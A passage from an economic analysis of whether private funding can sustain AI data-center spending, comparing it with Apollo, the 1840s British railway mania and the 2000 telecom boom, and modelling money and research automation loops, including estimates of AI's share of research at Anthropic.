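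Brill manages bond funds that may hold these companies' debt, but his figures agree with FactSet's, and they suggest that a default by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft is very unlikely in the next few years. However, EBITDA overstates how much money these companies have to repay lenders, because it leaves out the loss of value of their chips, which they must replace every few years. That loss is one of the largest costs of AI computing and is growing quickly.

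The reply also answers a narrower question than the one the Bank raised, because hyperscalers could stay solvent while highly indebted data center owners and model developers failed. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, takes a position between the two. It judges the risks to the financial system moderate but argues that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings. It also notes that share prices have risen much further than the prices of AI companies' debt would suggest. Part of that gap is normal, because shareholders gain from a great success while lenders only get their money back. But the gap also means that shares have further to fall if AI companies do only moderately well.

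### Many funders compared with one legislature

Apollo had a single funder, so NASA had nowhere else to turn once Congress and the White House agreed to give it less money. A hyperscaler that finds bonds too expensive can sell shares, rent data centers from a developer or borrow from a private lender, and no vote can cut off all of these sources at once. But these funders all depend on demand for AI computing, so having many of them protects a hyperscaler less than it might seem. A pension plan may own Amazon shares, a data center fund and a private credit fund, and all three investments lose money if that demand falls short of expectations.

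NASA could plan around each appropriation for a year, whereas investors change the price of new money every trading day. This gives companies earlier warnings but also lets conditions worsen within weeks. Investors can't easily take back money they have already provided. Those who bought Alphabet's new shares and notes before the October fall could sell them to somebody else, but Alphabet kept the $41 billion. A loss of confidence therefore threatens next year's data centers much more than the ones already under construction.

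Past borrowing becomes a burden when a company has to cut spending. NASA never had this problem because it had no lenders of its own. Oracle has signed data center leases that run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capital spending for the current financial year. If it stopped ordering chips, it would still have to pay that rent as the buildings opened, using whatever revenue it then had from customers.

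## How earlier privately funded booms ended

Private funding by itself did not sustain spending in two earlier booms, British railways in the 1840s and US telecoms around 2000. Three years after their peaks, railway investment had fallen by 70% and telecom investment by about half. Both industries still spent at least as much as before their booms, and the public kept using the tracks and cables, so investors bore the heaviest losses.

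### British railways in the 1840s

Private investors paid for practically all of Britain's railways, while governments elsewhere, including in the United States, helped to finance theirs. Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) puts British railway investment at £43.9 million in 1847, nine times the 1843 level. That was more than double Britain's military spending and 7.3% of GDP, about three times the share forecast for the five hyperscalers in 2026.

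Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, says most of the investors had never owned shares before. They included Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. But according to the research website Railway Mania, most of the capital came from experienced people, often with local knowledge. Both can be true if the newcomers put in small sums.

Parliament had to approve each line, because a railway company needed legal power to make landowners sell. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 4,538 in 1846 and only eight in 1850. Speculation peaked in the autumn of 1845, but investment kept rising until 1847, since a line took about a year to start and several more to finish. By then many shareholders were struggling to make the further payments they owed, companies were abandoning schemes, and a financial panic had begun.

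The deeper problem was a shortage of traffic. As new lines opened, annual revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848. Odlyzko argues that investors could have predicted this from reliable figures available at the time. Companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for none. Even in 1850 they invested £13.1 million, more than in any year before 1845.

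Charlotte Brontë's railway shares started at £50 and once reached £120, but by late 1849 they had fallen to £20. Promoters had promised dividends of 10%. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) gives the average dividend on ordinary shares in 1850 as 1.83%, when government bonds paid 3% to 3.5%. Railway bonds and preference shares, which have first claim on a company's profits, paid 5% with almost no defaults. Parliament had limited how much the companies could borrow, so ordinary shareholders absorbed nearly all the losses.

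The railways stayed in use. The network grew from 2,441 miles in 1845 to 6,621 in 1850 and 10,433 in 1860, and its revenue more than quadrupled over those fifteen years. But some of the track was a lasting waste. Odlyzko (2016) cites an estimate by Mark Casson that in 1914, when the British network was near its largest, it had 50% more track than it needed.

Investors also came back in the 1860s and paid for about as much new track as in the 1840s. The financing was more complicated this time and hid how much the companies owed. That boom ended in crashes in 1866 and 1867.

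### US telecoms from 1996 to 2003

Phone, mobile and cable companies paid for the telecom boom with revenue from customers and large sums from lenders and shareholders. Their US capital spending rose from $55.3 billion in 1996 to $118.1 billion in 2000, according to *Broadband Investment Continues Trending Down in 2016* (Brogan, 2017). Brogan works for USTelecom, a trade association that used the data to question a 2015 regulation, but that dispute does not affect the figures for 2000.

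Carriers had built networks for traffic and revenue that arrived too slowly. According to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*, revenue peaked in 1998, two years before capital spending did. Many carriers could see the slowdown by 2000 but had signed two- to three-year contracts to complete their networks. Capital spending therefore fell only 6% in 2001, then 35% in 2002 and another 21% in 2003, to $57 billion.

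According to the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, telecom providers took on nearly $1 trillion in debt and lost $2 trillion in market value. The industry also cut almost 193,000 jobs between January 2000 and November 2003.

Much of the new fiber-optic cable lay unused for years, but it didn't wear out. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) judges that the fiber eventually proved useful, although companies had often built it at the wrong time and financed it in the wrong way. Later growth needed much less money. US internet traffic grew 3.4-fold from 2011 to 2016, while yearly capital spending rose only from $68 billion to $76 billion. According to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report*, the industry spent $89.6 billion in 2024, below the 2000 peak even without adjusting for inflation.

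### Spending after the peak

The table shows each year's spending as a share of the peak year's, without adjusting for inflation. It includes an earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, because that one made money for its investors.

| Effort | Peak year | One year later | Three years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 1847 | 75% | 30% | 22% |
| British railways, 1830s | 1839 | 88% | 49% | 45% |
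| US telecoms | 2000 | 94% | 48% | 53% |
| NASA | fiscal 1966 | 93% | 71% | 57% |
| Apollo alone | fiscal 1966 | 98% | 68% | 31% |
| Wartime research office (OSRD) | 1945 | winding down | 0% | 0% |

The figures for NASA and Apollo come from *Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008). Its NASA totals are lower than the appropriations given earlier, probably because they leave out construction and administration. The appropriations peaked in fiscal 1965 and were at 99% of that peak after one year, 88% after three and under 76% after five. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development* gives OSRD's 1945 budget as $167 million. The budget fell to zero when the agency closed at the end of 1947.

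NASA's funding looks less steady after adjusting for inflation. In 2006 dollars, it kept 90%, 63% and 45% of its peak. US consumer prices rose about 13% between 2000 and 2005, which lowers the telecoms' five-year figure from 53% to about 46%. British prices fell after 1847, so adjusting raises the five-year figure for the 1840s railways, to 23% using wholesale prices or 31% using consumer prices. The 23% figure is probably better, because food was unusually expensive in 1847 and food prices had little to do with the cost of building a railway.

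Three years after the peak, spending in the two private booms had fallen by a larger share than NASA's, though OSRD's had fallen to zero. Some private investment continued because customers were still buying train tickets and phone calls. Telecom investment at its lowest was slightly above its 1996 level, and railway investment in 1852 was twice that of 1843. Apollo and OSRD had no such customers, and their spending went to zero.

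If the five hyperscalers' spending peaked at the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027 and then fell as telecom spending did, it would be about $525 billion three years later. If it fell as railway spending did in the 1840s, it would be about $325 billion. Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, in which the companies only replace what wears out, falls between the two at $441 billion.

These cases show that private funding does not guarantee durable spending. Historians study these booms largely because of how they ended, so the cases cannot establish that private funding makes spending fall faster, or how likely AI spending is to collapse. Cloud computing, which Wang and Chen list among past technology booms, was a large private buildout whose leading companies kept earning enough to continue.

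The 1830s railways also show that spending can fall even when the investment has not failed. Investment more than halved within five years of its peak, yet Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls that boom both wildly speculative and profitable for investors. The companies had finished the lines they planned, and enthusiasm for new ones took some years to return.

### Shares of GDP over longer periods

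Other large buildouts went on for decades. Van Nieuwerburgh compares average yearly investment in four of them with a projection for AI.

| US buildout | Period | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that companies build 200 gigawatts of new US data centers, four times what the country has now, and that every 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion, his estimate for a training campus. He spreads the $8.2 trillion total over eight years while GDP grows 5% a year. But 200 gigawatts is the most that announced and planned projects could add. If shortages of power, chips or money stopped half of it, AI's share of GDP would be 1.4%, below that of the railroads and highways.

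The highway figure of 1.6% of GDP looks too high. US GDP from 1956 to 1973 totaled about $14 trillion, and 1.6% of that is roughly $230 billion. Odlyzko puts the cost of the whole interstate system at $129 billion over 35 years, so if the 1.6% is correct, it must include other roads. Governments paid for the highways, so they are not evidence about private funding.

Averages also hide the peaks. Telecom investment reached about 1.5% of GDP at its height by Wachter and Wachter's estimate, nearly double its average.

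US railroads are the best evidence that a largely private buildout can last. Wachter and Wachter report that the network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, and continued to grow, to 254,000 in 1916. It later shrank because cars and highways replaced it. The individual companies were much less durable. American railroads relied more on debt than British ones, and Odlyzko notes that large parts of the industry went bankrupt several times in the nineteenth century. New investors kept building after others lost their money.

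### How AI differs from railways and telecoms

The leading AI spenders are far more profitable than most companies in the earlier booms. A new railway company of the 1840s had no income until its line opened, whereas Amazon and Alphabet have income from shopping, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Apricitas described big technology companies' earnings as healthy early in 2026 but "vastly outmatched" by the growth in their investment. Their profits make bankruptcy unlikely, but the companies could still choose to stop buying chips.

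Van Nieuwerburgh reports that AI data centers draw close to their full power around the clock, unlike the fiber that went unused after 2000. This is good evidence against a current glut but weaker evidence about returns, because model developers use much of the computing to build future models, partly with investors' money. The British railways were also in use, but they disappointed shareholders because each mile earned less than expected. Data centers could disappoint investors in the same way if the price of computing fell.

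Chips lose value much faster than track or fiber, which can make spending last longer or end sooner. At the 25% yearly loss that Wachter and Wachter assume, chips keep 42% of their value after three years and 24% after five. An oversupply of chips would therefore shrink quickly, and companies would have to start buying again to keep serving their customers. After 2000, by contrast, telecom companies could keep using their existing fiber for many years.

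For the same reason, investors in chips have less time to wait for demand. A railway that opened ten years before it was needed could still earn money once demand arrived, but a chip that old would be worth almost nothing.

### Tests for an AI bubble

In finance, a bubble is the part of a price that expected future earnings cannot justify. Wang and Chen write this as P = F + B, where P is the price, F the value of the expected earnings and B the bubble. Because nobody can observe F, they propose using an estimate of it to measure "residual exuberance", log P − log F. If analysts value a share at $100 and it trades at $150, residual exuberance is about 0.41.

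A high figure might only mean that the analysts were too cautious, so Wang and Chen combine five kinds of evidence:

- **Exposure to AI.** Researchers sort companies by how much of their revenue or spending depends on AI, and leave out those that merely mention it in their marketing.
- **Value.** They estimate each company's worth under several scenarios, such as slow adoption, falling prices or too many data centers, and compare the results with its market price.
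- **Price movements.** They test whether a price rises faster the higher it gets. In the equation Δy = α + βy + error, y is the previous price and Δy is the next change. In an ordinary market β is close to zero, and a value clearly above zero suggests explosive growth. Another method looks for growth that is faster than exponential, with swings that come closer and closer together.
- **Enthusiasm.** They check whether news coverage, new share sales and money flowing into AI funds are rising faster than forecasts of earnings.
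- **Payback.** They check whether AI revenue covers running costs and the user cost of capital.

Wang and Chen conclude that, as of May 2026, AI was "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They consider the leading chip companies well supported by sales, citing Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion. They see the most risk in highly valued private model developers, software companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects.

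This is a reasonable reading of other people's evidence, but Wang and Chen did not test it. They designed a study and did not carry it out, so they have no estimate of β or of residual exuberance for any AI company. Their division into safer and riskier parts is also less reassuring than it seems, because Nvidia's sales depend on the hyperscalers' spending, and part of that spending depends on the model developers that Wang and Chen consider risky.

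Even a clear result would be little help in predicting when spending will fall. The tests concern prices, and in the 1840s railway investment kept rising for about two years after speculation peaked. Wang and Chen also cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not lower the average return. A bubble warning is therefore a reason to expect a wider range of outcomes, including some very good ones.

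### Was Apollo a bubble too?

Didier Sornette, a professor at ETH Zurich who helped develop the test for faster-than-exponential growth, thinks public programs can be bubbles as well. In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), he defined a bubble in human affairs as a time when excessive public or political expectations lead to "over-enthusiasm and unreasonable investment and efforts", a definition that doesn't require a market price. If he is right, whether the money is public or private matters less than how long the funders stay enthusiastic.

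Gisler and Sornette apply this idea to Apollo. They argue that a small group of supporters, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, started the enthusiasm, which then became self-reinforcing. Vice President Johnson won over political and business leaders, whose support made it easier for others to follow. NASA's James Webb pointed out that 94% of the agency's investment went to some 20,000 private companies. People also took personal risks. In the years before Apollo, the military researcher John Stapp rode a rocket sled to test the human body's limits, breaking bones and permanently damaging his eyes.

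Their main argument against the usual explanation is that the Cold War continued after Apollo ended, so rivalry with the Soviet Union cannot explain the program by itself. They also think such bubbles benefit society, because people who soberly weighed costs and benefits would never attempt anything so risky. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014), which later restated the theory, treats "bubble" as a neutral term and suggests that major projects often proceed this way.

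The theory does explain well why supporters were far too optimistic that Apollo would lead to much larger projects in space. But much of Gisler and Sornette's own evidence describes cautious funders. Kennedy disliked the cost, and in 1963 he proposed sharing the Moon mission with the Soviet Union. The paper states that no high official seemed deeply concerned about the expense, yet it also reports that Kennedy's budget director warned him about the price in May 1961. Johnson later wrote that the program "had to be justified and money appropriated year after year". Most contractors kept their other businesses so they would not depend too heavily on space.

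Apollo's timing also fits a bubble poorly. In a financial bubble, investors stop putting in money when they lose faith in the returns. Apollo's budget began to fall before the landing, as NASA finished buying its equipment. It is also unclear whether the investment was "unreasonable", since Kennedy had a clear aim and NASA achieved it on time, at a cost within the range of the early estimates. Gisler and Sornette offer no equivalent of F, the justified value, against which to measure the excess, and without one almost any expensive project with keen supporters could count as a bubble.

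Legislatures and investors can both lose enthusiasm, but for different reasons. Apollo's supporters lost their strongest argument for more money once the program had achieved a Moon landing. Railway shareholders, who wanted dividends, lost faith when the lines opened and the accounts showed how little each mile earned. AI's investors are waiting for the same kind of evidence about earnings, and they see new accounts every three months.

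## Whether automation can pay for further investment

The Moon landings earned NASA no revenue to fund later ones, and any taxes on products that grew out of its research went to the Treasury rather than to NASA. AI that does valuable work can bring in money to develop its successor, and to some extent it already does. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure for future models.

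An automation loop is a cycle in which AI's output increases the money or research effort that goes into better AI. In the money loop, AI's work generates profit, which buys more computing. In the research loop, AI systems that do AI research develop better algorithms, which lead to AI systems that are more capable researchers.

Both loops were running in late 2026, but neither was strong enough to keep capex growing by 70% a year without outside capital. A stronger research loop would probably make companies want more chips, so they would still need outside capital.

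### How much growth the money loop can fund

A business that pays for its own expansion grows at a rate set by three quantities:

growth rate = share of cash reinvested × yearly cash earned per dollar of capital − depreciation

Capital here means chips, buildings and power equipment. The cash earned is revenue minus electricity, staff and other running costs. Depreciation is the share of its value that the capital loses each year.

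Suppose a company owns $100 billion of data centers that lose 20% of their value each year and earn 40 cents a year per dollar of value. If it reinvests all $40 billion, the first $20 billion replaces the lost value and the other $20 billion expands the total by 20%. To grow by 70% a year, the company would need to earn 90 cents per dollar. If it earned 40 cents but paid half of that in taxes, interest and dividends, it could replace its old equipment but not grow.

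Competition makes 90 cents hard to sustain. Rivals tend to keep building until equipment earns only its user cost, which is depreciation plus the return that funders require. A company that reinvests everything then grows at the required rate of return, so if funders require 10% a year, the industry can pay for growth of 10% a year. Self-funded growth of 70% needs a 70% return after depreciation, and returns that high attract competitors. To sustain them, AI would have to improve fast enough to raise earnings as quickly as competitors pushed them down.

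The cloud results give a rough idea of what the equipment earns now. Over the past year, the combined operating profit of AWS and Google Cloud rose by $55 billion at an annual rate, or about 25% of Amazon and Alphabet's 2025 capex. That profit is net of depreciation, so it would pay for growth of about 25% a year before tax. The figure is approximate, since some of the 2025 spending replaced old servers and some of the new equipment had not begun to depreciate. But it is close to the 23% a year at which the hyperscalers' operating cash flow had been growing, and far below 70%.

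The size of the economy limits how long investment can keep growing at its recent rate, even if the industry is very profitable. If the five hyperscalers' capex grew 70% a year from an estimated 3.4% of US GDP in 2027, while the economy grew 3% a year, it would exceed GDP by 2034. Automation can therefore pay for investment growth at the recent rate for long only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

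### The research loop and its equation

Railways and telephone companies also reinvested their profits, so the money loop is familiar. The research loop has precedents too, since better chips have long helped engineers design the next ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. The group includes senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

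dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

- A is the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work a model gets out of a given amount of computing. dA/dt is how fast it improves over time, t.
- R is research effort, which counts both human and AI researchers and allows for their skill and speed. (Chan and colleagues write it as E.)
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower.
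- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, steady effort produces steady percentage growth. If β is 1, steady effort adds the same amount to A every year, so percentage growth keeps falling.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with a multiple of A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

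growth rate of A = constant × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the work, so full automation is not enough to make progress accelerate.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values for λ ÷ β between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Chan and colleagues assume that software alone currently doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. The table shows the results of their method for those averages and for two less favorable cases.

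| λ | β | λ ÷ β | First doubling of A | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 4.5 months | 8.1 months | 14.4 months |

In the top row, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the evidence does not rule out the bottom row, because the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values well below 1 (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71). The third interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

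The central estimates may also be too high. They come from years when computing was growing quickly, and some of the gains attributed to software may have been possible only with larger training runs. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting people who published papers, which could make the result too high or too low. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including those could raise the ratio.

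### How scarce computing weakens the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × computing<sup>0.45</sup>. Suppose R weights its two inputs by these exponents and the amount of computing stays fixed. When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, but R rises by only 46%. The exponent in the growth equation becomes 0.55λ − β, or 0.77 − 1.01, which is negative. The ninth doubling then takes about 17 months instead of half a month.

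With these values of λ and β, the loop accelerates without more chips only if labor's weight is above 0.72. That threshold may be too high, because Ho and Whitfill's λ is meant to measure the return to labor alone. But labor and computing grew together in their data, so their λ probably includes some of the return to computing as well.

The weights also assume that extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips, but nobody knows to what extent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. In the paper's baseline model, labor and computing are strong substitutes. In an alternative model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity is close to zero. Millions of AI researchers would then add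 almost nothing unless the company also bought more chips.

The two results come from the same limited data, so the answer depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at full size. Researchers can already extrapolate from small training runs to larger ones for some purposes, and Chan and colleagues think better methods are plausible.

The case in which chips are essential matters most for funding, because the research loop would then stall unless the money loop or outside investors kept paying for computing. AI systems that do research would also make each additional chip more valuable, so a company would want to spend more on computing as its AI improved.

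Tasks that AI cannot do create another limit. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model by treating research tasks as complements, so that a shortage of one holds back the rest. In the model, more efficient AI adds research effort on tasks that AI can already do, while more capable AI shrinks the share that only people can do. Human tasks would therefore limit the gains from cheaper copies of the same AI researcher sooner than the gains from better ones. Some steps also take time no matter who does them, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more.

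### AI's share of research at the leading developers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, mainly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Chan and colleagues report the figure for supervised research work, which comes from a later Anthropic publication.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
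| R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 |
| Chose a better next research step than the researcher had | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the small-model code four times faster, so Claude is far ahead of people on this task. But the task has a fixed goal and a clear score. The comparison of next steps is closer to real research judgment, though it favors the models because Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

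In an open-ended project on AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best achievable one, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The other leading developers have published less. According to statements collected by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google uses it in almost all work that involves writing code or coming up with research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own AI grew 100-fold in six months. This is stronger evidence than a survey, because chips are scarce and OpenAI could have used them for experiments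 or paying customers instead.

AI has done less well at choosing and completing whole research projects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers frontier agents produced in their tests. The paper describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review, but only for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at a main conference. AI seems to be taking over the work of doing research much faster than the choice of what to study.

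### How much faster research has become

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. It also says the eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Such answers are weak evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a similar staff survey from earlier in the year and concluded that it showed little about overall risk, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions (METR, 2026). METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That survey separated speed from value because people use AI for many extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth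 doing (METR, 2026). For example, a researcher may make ten charts in the time one used to take without becoming ten times as useful.

Controlled studies, by contrast, can understate how much AI helps. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. When METR repeated the trial, programmers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to do them without it. METR (2026) therefore considers its newer estimate a likely lower bound.

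Overall progress also speeds up by less than the workforce does, because experiments still take time and chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that labor would have to become about five times faster for progress to double. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the labor gain it had observed, which Greenblatt thinks is much too pessimistic.

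The best direct evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and examined benchmark scores, computing, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

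METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration. He argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that accounting for those chips brings AI's share below half. This does not contradict METR's finding about training computing, because research computing is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, AI still set off much of the acceleration, but Anthropic also had to pay for the additional chips.

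The dispute affects what Anthropic tells investors. Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). To meet the threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, not extra computing, must be the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

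### Is the research loop self-sustaining yet?

Research can be twice as fast as before without continuing to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in human labor, computing or other outside inputs. In their model, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms

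They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort had also tripled. They estimate the last number at 6.5 from the historical relationship between computing and the index. Each point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

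One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a ninefold rise. If productivity only doubled, the top of the range in METR's survey, each point added about 4%.

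This margin is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the fourfold gain would exceed it. However, research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold since AI began doing so much of the coding, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing. The loop was probably not self-sustaining in 2026, but this is a best guess from poor data.

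### Models that combine research and money

Several economic models combine the two loops. In *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, investment pays for computing and better software, which together automate tasks. Automation raises economic output, which provides more resources and a stronger incentive to invest in AI. The model includes limits such as energy, frictions in investment, and tasks that hold back production when other tasks become cheap. Users can run it with their own assumptions, which makes it better for exploring what those assumptions imply than for testing whether they are right.

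Cunningham and colleagues also extend their model to include money. In this version, the money loop can accelerate progress even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone. This happens if a 1% increase in computing improves AI enough to raise revenue by more than 1%, and the extra revenue is spent on more computing. If revenue rises by less than 1%, the money loop can still help, because its strength adds to that of the research loop and the two together may pass a threshold that neither would pass alone.

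Cunningham and colleagues call this effect "self-evidently" real for individual AI companies but have not estimated its strength. They expect it to work more slowly than the research loop because chips and power plants take time to build. They also note that frontier developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's has grown much faster, but outside investment still pays for most of the developers' spending.

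Automation may add enough output to the whole economy to pay for further investment, yet still not earn enough for the companies that fund it. A hospital that uses AI to treat more patients adds to output, but a hyperscaler can buy chips only with the part of that gain it receives as revenue.

### Why the gains may not reach the funders

Suppose each dollar of AI capital produces a dollar's worth of benefit for customers every year, and the sellers keep 40 cents of it after running costs. After replacing the 20% of capital that depreciates each year, they can pay for 20% growth. If competition then cuts their share to 25 cents, growth falls to 5%, even though AI is just as useful. Research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that users keep most of the benefit. The researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and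 the answers implied a value far above the companies' revenue.

The research loop could make this worse by speeding up the fall in prices. Faster hardware progress would also make existing chips lose value sooner. If depreciation rose from 20% to 35%, capital earning 40 cents per dollar could fund growth of only 5%.

AI could also improve quickly in ways that do little to raise revenue. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. AI can practice research on algorithms almost without limit because the results are quick and checkable, which is not true of much paid work. A developer's research might therefore accelerate for a year or more while its revenue grew no faster.

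Slow tasks outside AI companies are another obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Data center builders also face delays. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. When companies have cash but cannot get power or chips, some of the extra money only raises prices.

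Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how quickly people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years, though most of that period came before 2026's rapid growth in AI revenue. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Gains on that scale would not pay for a trillion dollars of capex a year.

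Software companies are a large exception to slow AI adoption. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, which would have been impossible if every customer adopted AI slowly. Programmers can try a new tool in an afternoon and test whether its code works. Slow adoption is a much stronger objection for hospitals, courts and factories. The hyperscalers will eventually need customers like these, because programming alone is too small a market to support their plans.

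Slow adoption also hurts investors more than users. If a hospital takes five years longer than expected to use AI well, its patients still benefit in the end, but the chips bought to serve it will have lost most of their value.

### Capital that arrives before the returns

Investors who expect automation to pay off can supply the money before it does, which makes the surge both faster and more fragile. Expectations are high. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. An investor who believed either forecast would accept years of losses for a stake in the company that reached that point first.

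The growth formula shows what happens if investors change their minds. Suppose an industry has $100 billion of capital, which earns 40 cents per dollar and loses 20% of its value each year. Investors expect AI to become much more profitable, so for three years they provide enough money for the industry's capital to grow by 70% a year, and then they stop.

| Year | Capital at start | Cash earned | Outside money | Total spending |
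|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion | $90 billion |
| 2 | $170 billion | $68 billion | $85 billion | $153 billion |
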